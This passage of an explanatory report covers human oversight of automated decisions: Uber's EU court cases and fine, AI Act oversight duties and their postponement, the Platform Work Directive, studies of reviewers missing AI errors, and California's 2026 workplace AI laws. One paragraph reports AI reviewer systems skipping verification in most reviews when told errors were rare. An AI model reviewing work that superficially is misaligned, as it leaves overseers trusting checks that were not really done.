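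On appeal, the judges considered the cumulative effect of Uber's automated pricing. Each fare is a small matter, but the system prices every ride, and the court reasoned that these "successive decisions" together determine a driver's income, in a passage quoted by the AI Incident Database. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Uber, Ola found to violate drivers' rights including by unfair automated decisions* lists the decisions that met the test, including assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers and calculating the probability that a driver is committing fraud.

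The drivers mainly gained information. The court ordered the companies to explain the logic behind the decisions and did not accept trade secrets as a reason to withhold what a driver needs to understand them. Uber did not comply in time. In October 2023, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties in a case about two of the drivers, plus €4,000 for each further day. The EU's Court of Justice was more cautious about trade secrets in a 2025 case about another credit agency. It held that a company must explain the procedure it actually applied, but may submit trade secrets to a regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

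### The fine against Uber

A much larger penalty followed in August 2026, when the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software automatically blocked drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings between 2018 and 2022, and it closed accounts permanently if the ratings stayed low. Uber also failed to tell drivers enough about this. The judges in the Amsterdam lawsuit had weighed a review that did take place, but the regulator found no review in this case. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French authority that received the original complaint, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention".

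Uber disputes this and has appealed. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that fraud suspensions were usually brief, as Sterling reported in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It also called the fine disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year out of five and leaves out temporary blocks, so it is weak evidence of how many people lost income. Uber also says it dropped these policies years ago, according to ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026).

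The fine comes to about 1.85 percent of Uber's turnover, against a legal maximum of 4 percent. It shows that breaching Article 22 can be expensive even for a very large company. But the fine came six years after more than 170 French drivers complained in 2020, and none of the money goes to them. A Swiss group that helped the drivers is preparing a class action for compensation. Courts also often reduce or annul big GDPR fines on appeal. By one count that PPC Land cites, nearly 40 percent of the €7.1 billion in fines announced so far has been annulled or is under challenge.

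### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 22 of the GDPR mostly applies to decisions made without human involvement. Article 14 of the AI Act sets out what the people overseeing high-risk AI systems must be able to do. These systems include those used for hiring, managing and dismissing workers, scoring credit, assessing students and deciding on public benefits, as well as AI safety components in products such as medical devices. Article 14 also covers systems that only advise, so a company cannot avoid it by having a clerk confirm each result.

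The Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse the provider could reasonably foresee. It must be stricter where the risk is greater or the system acts more independently. The provider builds in whatever safeguards are technically feasible and identifies others for the deployer to put in place.

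Article 14 then lists five things the overseer must be able to do. The table applies them to a hypothetical tool that a ride-hailing company has bought from a software firm to look for fraud by drivers.

| What the overseer must be able to do | What the software firm could build | What the ride-hailing company could do |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions | Documented error rates, and a warning that roadworks can look like deliberate detours | Train reviewers on real mistakes and give them time to watch for new ones |
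| Remain aware of automation bias | A screen that shows the trip records before the fraud score | Slip in cases with known errors to see whether reviewers catch them |
| Interpret the output correctly | A list of the trips that raised the score | Teach reviewers that a score of 80 may not mean an 80 percent chance of fraud |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A button that restores the account at once | Let reviewers use it without harming their own performance ratings |
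| Intervene, or halt the system safely with a "stop" button or similar procedure | A halt that leaves pay and current trips intact | Decide who may stop it, and on what signs |

A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate. A second confirmation adds little if neither person has looked into the case, as happened with Uber's two reviewers in Kraków.

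Article 14 is weak because it concerns what overseers are *able* to do, and only "as appropriate and proportionate". A provider can supply a well-designed override button that overseers never use. The Act names automation bias, which is unusual for a statute, but awareness of a bias may not cure it. Experiments are needed to test whether reviewers perform better under such rules.

### Deployers, explanations and fines

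Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. These requirements come close to meaningful human control, but they do not mention time for oversight. An overworked employee could argue that "support" includes more time, but the Act sets no minimum.

Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. They must keep any logs they control for at least six months. Employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, and deployers must tell people when such a system is involved in decisions about them. A platform that develops its own software, as Uber does, has the duties of both provider and deployer.

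For most of these systems, Article 86 gives a right to an explanation to anyone who suffers a serious adverse decision based on the system's output. The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22, this right covers decisions that a person made with the help of AI. It does not apply where other EU law already provides for an explanation, and it does not entitle anyone to a new decision.

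Providers and deployers that breach their duties face fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower). The maximum for giving the authorities false information is €7.5 million or 1 percent. Both percentages are below the GDPR's maximum of 4 percent. Anyone can complain to the national market surveillance authority, but the Act does not create a private right to sue for damages.

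The AI Act may not cover some simple systems. Its definition of AI requires some capacity to infer, which a fixed rule that blocks every driver rated below 4.6 stars probably lacks. Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply to that rule.

### The postponement

The high-risk duties were supposed to start in August 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now apply from December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring and credit tools, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The right to an explanation will probably be of little use before those dates, because it depends on the high-risk classification.

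The European Commission's main reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. A provider has to show that people can "effectively" oversee its system, and without a standard it cannot know what test an inspector will apply. Several governments had also been slow to appoint inspection authorities. If the rules had started earlier, companies might have spent heavily on the wrong safeguards or kept useful products out of Europe. Small companies might have been hurt most, because large ones can afford lawyers to guess at what an unclear rule requires.

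However, the people whom the systems judge bear the burden of the delay. For hiring and credit tools it lasts 16 months, longer than AI agents took to make their leap on the Remote Labor Index. The Act also generally exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2030. Each month of delay therefore allows more systems onto the market that may never have to meet Article 14. Companies that had prepared on time also got no reward for doing so.

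The argument about standards is convincing for providers, who must build something that an inspector can test. It is much weaker for deployers, because an employer does not need a technical standard to choose a competent reviewer, give that person authority and tell the staff. The EU could have let those duties start on time and postponed the rest.

### Proposed changes to Article 22

The Commission also wants to change the GDPR. A separate part of the Digital Omnibus, which it proposed in November 2025, would turn Article 22 from a right to avoid automated decisions into a list of conditions under which companies may make them. The three conditions would be much the same as today's exceptions, but a company could rely on contractual necessity even if a human could have made the decision.

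Supporters can say that the change makes the law clearer, since businesses already automate many decisions on the basis of a contract. But it would remove one of the best arguments against a company like Uber, that it could have had a person review the case first. PPC Land believes the Dutch analysis would have reached a different conclusion under the new text. The finding that Uber did not inform its drivers properly rests on other articles and would be harder for the company to avoid.

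The change was still a proposal when the Dutch authority fined Uber in August 2026. Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* lists the existing article as in force in the EU but repealed in the United Kingdom, where four new articles have replaced it. Britain, where most of the drivers in the Amsterdam cases worked, generally allows significant automated decisions if people can learn about them, contest them and get human intervention. It keeps tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records.

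### The Platform Work Directive

According to the Commission's figures, about 43 million people in the EU work through apps. The Platform Work Directive gives them more protection than Article 22 of the GDPR. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract, or any decision that does equivalent harm. Article 22's three exceptions do not apply, so a platform cannot avoid the rule by asking drivers to consent to automated decisions. The rule also protects people who are genuinely self-employed.

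The directive separately requires human oversight of the whole system, not just of individual decisions. At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how automated decisions affect workers, and must involve the workers' representatives. Platforms need enough staff for this, with the competence, training and authority to override the software. Unlike the AI Act, the directive protects those staff from dismissal or other punishment for doing so. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, or shows that decisions have violated workers' rights, the platform must change the system or stop using it.

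Workers are also entitled to an explanation and to a review with a written answer within two weeks. If a platform suspends or dismisses them, it must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. Platforms may not process data about workers' emotional or psychological state. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls the work, the law presumes that the worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise.

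Mistakes seem to be common enough to justify these rules. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared. The answers are self-reported and come from outside Europe, but even a much lower rate would mean many people losing their income by mistake.

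Member states had until December 2, 2026, to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026), an article on the Hungarian news site 444. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic have adopted parts of it, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws on the employment status of platform workers. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted only three countries, leaving out Lithuania, and found that eight, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. Unions also warn that some governments plan to weaken existing labor law (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*).

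The Commission can take governments that miss deadlines to the Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for being late to put a directive on whistleblowers into national law. That case took years, and such fines go to the EU budget.

### One driver's case

Suppose a driver in Tallinn, Estonia, opens the app and finds their account closed for suspected fraud. The software had flagged nine long detours in a month, which the driver had taken to avoid roadworks.

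If Estonia's new law follows the directive, a human should have made the decision, and the driver should have received written reasons that same day. A notice that mentions only "irregular activity" would not be enough. The driver can ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply. The driver can easily document the roadworks if the platform reveals which nine trips it means. If the reviewer accepts the explanation, the platform has to restore the account or, if that is impossible, pay compensation.

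The driver's case is harder if the platform replies within the two weeks, over a named employee's signature, that it has reviewed the file and stands by its decision. The driver then has to show that the employee merely approved the software's finding. The useful evidence would be how long the employee had the file open, whether anyone looked at a map, and how often the team overrules the software, all of which is stored on the platform's servers. The directive lets a court order the platform to disclose relevant evidence, but the driver has to get to court first, probably without an income.

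A driver in Paris with the same problem would be worse off, because France has not yet written the directive into law, and workers generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until their government does. The driver would have to rely on the GDPR, which lets them ask the platform whether it made an automated decision and what logic it used. The platform has a month to answer, or up to three in complicated cases. Many people would not know to ask. In a survey by the Dutch authority, nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention.

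If the platform admits that software acted alone, the driver in Paris has a strong case under Article 22, since closing an account clearly has a significant effect. The platform might claim that the contract made automation necessary, but then it must provide a person to hear the driver's objection. If it says that an employee took part, the Amsterdam ruling helps the driver, though it does not bind French judges. To get compensation, the driver must also prove a loss. Average earnings from earlier weeks would give a fair estimate of the loss from the closed account. Losses from the weeks before the closure, when the platform may have used the same fraud score to send better rides to other drivers, would be much harder to estimate.

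From December 2027, the AI Act should let both drivers complain to another authority. It should also give them a right to an explanation of the software's role where other EU law does not already provide one. The platform would have to show that the employee who signed the letter was competent and had the authority to disagree. But those duties might not apply if the platform had been using the same software since before that date without significant changes to its design.

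## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch AI errors

Europe's rules on human review are based on the assumption that people who check a machine's output will usually notice its errors. Researchers have tested this on recruiters, bankers, doctors, army cadets and students, mostly by giving them advice the researchers knew was wrong or biased. In most of these experiments the reviewers missed many of the errors, and in some they also rejected good advice. Whether review does more good than harm depends on how often reviewers make each kind of mistake and how often the machine is wrong.

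### The case against relying on reviewers

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other official texts on human oversight of public-sector software. Some restrict decisions that software makes alone, as the GDPR does. Others leave the final decision to an official's discretion. The most demanding require "meaningful" oversight by someone who understands the tool, can override it and considers other information.

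Green argues that hardly any evidence supports these policies, because people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. Police in London believed matches from a live facial recognition system about three times as often as the matches were correct. American judges, by contrast, often depart from risk scores, typically to detain people whose scores favor release. They also tend to be harsher with Black defendants than with white defendants who have the same score.

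Green's second objection is that promising human review makes a bad tool look acceptable. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, partly because judges were free to disregard it. Green argues that if officials don't trust a tool without frequent corrections, they should improve it or stop using it. Human review also shifts the blame from the managers who bought the software to the front-line employee who failed to correct it.

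Most evidence in 2021 suggested that human reviewers often miss AI errors, but child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's mistakes. Much of the other research involved laypeople or older prediction software, so it did not show how well professionals would do or whether advice in fluent prose would be harder to resist.

### Biased advice on hiring and lending

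European Commission researchers ran one of the largest tests with professionals. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much borrowed money to return, and the professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

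One group of professionals decided alone, a second had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a "generic" AI that favored men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on its AI might lead them to discriminate. Despite the warning, they followed the generic AI as readily as the second group followed the fair one. Professionals who decided alone slightly favored women. That preference disappeared among those with the fair AI, and those with the generic AI discriminated against women.

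Yet these professionals often went against the AI's advice. Even when it graded one applicant clearly above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe this as algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The AI's bias still influenced the professionals' choices, even though they ignored much of what was useful in its advice.

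In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) found that people imitated the AI much more closely. They asked 528 Americans to screen resumes, with four minutes to choose three of five candidates for an interview. Two candidates were white, two were Asian, Black or Hispanic, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was unqualified and was included to check whether participants were paying attention. Without AI advice, or with neutral advice, people chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When a simulated AI recommended only white candidates for high-status jobs, about 90 percent of choices favored white candidates, and about 90 percent favored non-white candidates when it recommended only them. When the AI's bias was milder, people's choices showed similarly mild bias.

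Thinking poorly of the AI gave participants limited protection from its influence. Those who rated its recommendations as poor were still 44.6 percent less likely to prefer white candidates for high-status jobs when the AI recommended only non-white ones. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations before the screening seemed to shift some choices by about 13 percent, but no individual comparison was statistically significant.

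The 90 percent figure probably overstates what would happen in an ordinary hiring round. Most participants were not recruiters, they were short of time, and because the candidates were equally good, they could use the AI as a tie-breaker without choosing a worse one. The equal qualifications also meant that no single choice was clearly wrong, and the discrimination was visible only in the pattern across many choices. This is a problem for any law that relies on reviewing one file at a time, because a reviewer working that way cannot see the pattern.

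### Doctors and wrong diagnoses

Medical experiments can measure mistakes more directly, because a diagnosis is usually right or wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers gave half of the physicians unaltered suggestions and gave the other half suggestions with errors inserted in three of the six cases.

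Graders who did not know which group a physician was in scored reasoning at 84.9 percent for physicians given error-free AI advice and 73.3 percent for those given flawed advice, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. The flawed advice contained errors in only half of the cases, so if both groups did equally well on the other half, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases where they appeared. The trial had no group without AI, so we can't determine from it whether flawed advice is worse than none.

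Training does have other benefits. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), an announcement of a talk on this research, mentions another trial in which an AI literacy course raised diagnostic accuracy by 27.5 points. But getting good answers from a model seems to be a different skill from rejecting a bad one.

Experience helps more, but even very experienced reviewers miss many AI errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones.

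*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports more favorable results. In the experiment, 46 physicians from 21 countries answered dermatology questions, first alone and then after seeing an AI answer with cited sources. Over 736 decisions, their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 of their own mistakes and abandoned 23 correct answers. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 64.6 percent of the time.

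Checking an AI's cited sources can make a doctor more confident in a wrong answer. When physicians saw no support for a wrong AI answer in its sources, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought a source supported the wrong answer, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign the supportive-looking citations, so harder questions could explain part of the gap.

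Evidence from ordinary clinics is scarcer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial in real consultations, compared the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help with the notes of those who did not. A classifier could barely tell them apart, which suggests that the physicians did not copy the chatbot's assessments wholesale. However, the trial included no planted errors, so it did not test whether the physicians would have caught one.

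### When review adds more errors than it removes

Suppose a benefits office uses a tool that decides 1,000 cases and gets 100 of them wrong. Reviewers look at every case, catch 30 percent of the errors, and wrongly overturn 5 percent of the correct decisions.

The reviewers correct 30 of the 100 wrong decisions, but they also overturn 5 percent of the 900 correct ones, which adds 45 errors. The office ends up with 115 errors, 15 more than if nobody had reviewed anything. The reviewers are six times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a correct one, so they have some ability to tell them apart. They still add more errors than they fix because they see nine correct decisions for every wrong one.

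The 30 percent catch rate is realistic. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. The 5 percent rate of wrongful corrections is only an assumption, since many experiments don't measure it.

The general condition needs three quantities. Let *e* be the tool's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that reviewers correct, and *d* the share of its correct outputs that they wrongly overturn. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice about German listings, calls these two kinds of intervention corrective and detrimental overrides. The error rate after review is

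*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*d*

Review reduces errors only if this is smaller than *e*, which simplifies to

*c* / *d* > (1 − *e*) / *e*

For a tool that errs in 10 percent of cases, the right-hand side is 9, so reviewers must be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a correct one. The table shows how quickly the required ratio rises as tools become more accurate.

| Tool's error rate | Catch rate needed if reviewers wrongly overturn 5% | Most they may wrongly overturn if they catch 30% |
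|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 7.5% |
| 10% | 45% | 3.3% |
| 5% | 95% | 1.6% |
| 1% | Impossible | 0.3% |

When a tool is very accurate, even reviewers who catch every error make the results worse overall if they wrongly overturn slightly more than 1 percent of its correct outputs. A review rule that made sense for a mediocre system may therefore do harm after an upgrade, even if the same staff work just as carefully.

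Some results from medicine fit this pattern. In the dermatology study, Chanda and colleagues' figures for questions rated by three physicians imply that the AI alone was right about 88 percent of the time. The physicians reached 82.6 percent with its help. The AI clearly made them more accurate, though probably no more accurate than the AI alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, those who could use a language model scored 76 percent and those with conventional resources 74 percent, not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians with conventional resources, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*.

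An office can end up with fewer errors without finding better reviewers. If the tool can identify 200 doubtful cases that contain 80 of the 100 errors, reviewers who look only at those cases will fix 24 errors and introduce 6, leaving 82 errors instead of 115. But nobody will review the cases containing the other 20 errors, including those in which the tool gave a wrong answer with high confidence.

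The condition also gives all errors equal weight. In the first example, reviewers fix 30 errors and create 45, so the review is worthwhile if a corrected error matters more than 1.5 times as much as a new one. Wrongly cutting off a family's benefits may well be that much worse than wrongly paying for another month. An agency that reviews only refusals makes this judgment implicitly, and it would do better to state and justify the weights it uses.

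### What helped reviewers and what did not

Feedback made one of the clearest differences to whether people caught AI errors. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave people difficult questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then had them discuss five of the questions with an AI assistant. Some assistants argued for the right answer every time and others for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they went along with a consistently wrong assistant 21 percent of the time and a consistently right one 67 percent. Without feedback, they did not learn which assistant to trust, and went along with the wrong one 48 percent of the time and the right one 38 percent.

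Many reviewers in real jobs don't get such feedback. A bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed complained about this lack of feedback and also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

Having reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer is promising, but the evidence is less direct. *Is That Clear?* (2026) summarizes research finding that designs that make people deliberate reduce overreliance, although people like them less. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants made an identification first and then saw the AI's advice. The rate of switching to a wrong answer on that advice was 9.0 percent among the general public and 3.9 percent among cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. Those rates are far lower than the radiologists' losses, but the tasks differ too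 much to attribute the gap to deciding first. The cadets may also have been more careful people before they arrived at West Point. Deciding first has the practical advantage of leaving a record of what the reviewer thought before seeing the AI's answer, and Uber had no such record to show the Amsterdam court.

None of these experiments tested the obvious remedy of more time on its own. The physicians in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, compared with the bank clerk's 96 seconds, and flawed advice still misled them. Time probably helps only if the reviewer has something to check the output against. Clinicians who correct notes made by speech recognition usually do, because they were in the room. *For the record* reports that their review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 percent, a far better result than most reviewers of diagnoses or resumes achieve. Omissions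 are harder to spot, even in these notes. California's corroboration rule for dismissals similarly pushes the reviewer towards evidence beyond the software's output.

Warnings about particular cases can also work. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, three of them deliberately wrong. Half of the physicians also saw the model's usual accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each suggestion. Their reasoning scored 7.6 points higher than that of the other half (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The ratings came from three other AI models, so part of the gain is due to a second machine opinion. If all the models make the same mistake, the light will be green.

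Explanations of AI recommendations can help or hinder reviewers. Green found studies in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and *Is That Clear?* also notes that they can make people more likely to accept both good and bad advice. The format seems to matter. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of explanation for radiologists. According to *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, radiologists made the best diagnoses when shown step-by-step reasoning, but were more likely to follow a wrong suggestion when shown a list of possible diagnoses. A law that requires an explanation without specifying the format could therefore improve reviewers' decisions or make them more likely to accept errors.

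Distrust alone is a weak safeguard. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. A training slide on automation bias therefore looks like an insufficient way for a company to address Article 14's reference to it.

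### How to test a reviewer

An employer or regulator can measure how well a reviewer catches errors by inserting cases with known answers into the normal workload and recording what the reviewer does. *EduPanel* (2026) used this method with experts who checked AI ratings of teaching videos. The experts detected 29 percent of the planted errors when the AI's rating was off by two points, 41 percent at three points and 55 percent at four. A test made up of glaring errors would have overstated their ability to catch errors. Planted cases can also give reviewers the feedback they otherwise lack, if somebody shows them the right answers afterwards.

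The test must also include correct outputs, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. The proportion of errors must be realistic too. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) warns that planted defects can overstate detection, and notes that people searching for rare things tend to miss more of them. The reviewers in its own experiment were AI systems. When the experimenters told them that a drafter made errors 3 percent of the time, though the true figure was 30 percent, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews. When told the true figure, they looked something up in every review. Human reviewers may behave differently, but an employer who exaggerates a tool's accuracy still takes an avoidable risk.

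These experiments need a fairly large number of test cases. If a reviewer catches 30 of 100 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be from about 21 to 39 percent. If the reviewer catches 6 of 20, the range is about 10 to 50 percent. Wrongful overrides are even harder to measure because they are rare. If a reviewer wrongly overrides none of *n* correct cases, the true rate of wrongful overrides is below roughly 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. To show that the rate is under 0.3 percent, as the table requires for the most accurate tool, an employer would need about 1,000 correct cases without a single wrongful override. A team can reach that number by pooling its cases, but a weak reviewer may then go unnoticed among better colleagues.

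Discrimination needs a different test because it may not be visible in any single file. An employer could send different reviewers the same resume under different names, along with the AI's recommendation, and compare how often each version gets an interview. The employer would need many pairs of resumes and would have to remove the invented applicants before anyone offered them a job.

### Whether reviewers lose the skill to object

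Reviewers who regularly use AI may lose the skill to notice its mistakes, which would weaken human oversight over time.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* discusses a 2025 Polish study of 19 endoscopists and 1,443 colonoscopies, all performed without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4 percent after they had become used to working with it. A drop of six percentage points would matter to patients. But the study was observational. It compared two periods, and the patients, the workload or something else might have changed between them.

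In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, in a comparison planned in advance. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimeters in 28.3 percent of patients before the AI period, 26.7 percent during it and 27.2 percent afterwards. The rate for inexperienced doctors rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with AI and was 36.3 percent after the AI period. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change in either group from the first period to the last.

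The Norwegian result weakens the case for rapid deskilling, but it doesn't rule out a slower or smaller loss. The doctors did roughly 100 to 300 procedures each with AI, a small part of a career. The data are compatible with a drop of up to about a quarter in the experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp after AI compared with before. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last period.

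Even if doctors do lose skill, patients are not necessarily worse off while the AI is running. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* reports a Danish trial of 795 patients in which doctors found adenomas in 59.1 percent of patients with AI and 46.6 percent without it. The loss would matter when the system fails, or when it misses something a practiced doctor would have seen. Neither the Polish nor the Norwegian researchers tested the second possibility. Hospitals could keep scheduling some procedures without AI to give doctors practice and reveal any decline in skill, but detection would be lower for those patients if the Danish results hold.

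### Dignity and accountability

Some people would want a human check even if it never caught an error. Green accepts part of this view, citing the argument that justice for individuals requires human judgment when a decision involves ethics or context, and noting that people find it dehumanizing when algorithms evaluate them. Someone who has lost a job or a benefit may reasonably want a person to hear their side, answer questions and take responsibility for the decision.

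*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes two conditions for the argument from accountability, called tracking and tracing. Tracking means that the system's behavior responds to human reasons. Tracing means that one can follow the behavior back to a person who understood the system and could influence it. A manager who is formally responsible but neither understands the software nor can change it fails the tracing condition. The bank clerk with 300 scores a day, who would mainly be there to take the blame, fails it too.

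Dignity is a good reason to give people a hearing, but a weak reason to have an unseen employee approve scores, because people gain little respect from an approval they never learn about. A hearing may also make decisions more accurate. The break-even calculation assumes that reviewers catch a fixed share of errors, but that share should rise when someone brings facts the software never had, as the driver in Tallinn could by explaining the roadworks. The 45 people whose correct decisions the reviewers overturned also have dignity, so an agency that keeps a harmful check on principle owes them an explanation.

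Green proposes doing most of the scrutiny before an algorithm is used. A government agency would have to justify in writing why the algorithm suits the decision and present evidence that the planned human review works. It could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed the case and a democratic process had approved it. This approach fits the Commission's experiment, where removing gender and nationality from the AI was much easier than getting 477 professionals to resist its advice. The proposal would also delay useful tools, and officials would keep making their own mistakes in the meantime. It is harder to apply to private companies because no electorate approves a bank's software. A banking regulator could instead ask for both override rates before letting a bank count its clerks as a safeguard.

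## California's 2026 laws on firing, nursing and teaching

Reviewers catch more of a machine's errors when they have something to check its output against. California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, will require an employer that relies mainly on software to fire or discipline someone to have a person look for evidence that supports the decision. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026, and the requirement takes effect on July 1, 2027.

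That day, Newsom also signed AB 1979, which keeps AI from taking over tasks that require a medical license, and vetoed AB 2575, which would have protected nurses and doctors who overrule software. He signed AB 1331 and AB 1883, which limit workplace surveillance, and SB 951, which covers notice of layoffs caused by AI. Unions had warned Newsom that his choices would affect their support if he ran for president. They had pushed for nine AI bills and won seven, according to *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026).

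### From SB 7 to SB 947

Newsom had vetoed an earlier attempt, SB 7, in October 2025. The bill covered hiring and promotion as well as discipline and dismissal, and would have required employers to tell workers about a system before using it. HR Dive quotes his objection to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". He also thought the bill restricted employers too broadly and failed to address misuse directly. LegiScan's *CA SB7* (2025) records that the legislature let the veto stand in March 2026.

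By then its author, State Senator Jerry McNerney, had already introduced a replacement. Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026), a law firm's note to employers, describes a bill that covers only discipline and termination. Legislators then narrowed it further. An April version, summarized in the California Legislature's *SB 947*, would have banned "predictive behavior analysis" on workers, which might include forecasting who is about to quit. The final act forbids an employer to "predict and take adverse action against" someone for exercising legal rights. An employer could argue that it may still predict who will join a union, as long as it takes no adverse action against them.

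The last amendments came on August 21, ten days before the final vote. The digests in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show how much changed:

- "Worker" became "employee", and "deactivation", the usual term for closing an app worker's account, disappeared from the main rules.
- The right to a copy of the last 12 months of one's own data became a right to a description of it.
- The Labor Commissioner, the state official who handles workers' complaints, no longer had to enforce the act but merely could.

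The change from "worker" to "employee" probably excludes most Uber drivers, because California's Proposition 22 treats them as independent contractors. The European Union's Platform Work Directive, by contrast, protects people who work through apps even if they are genuinely self-employed.

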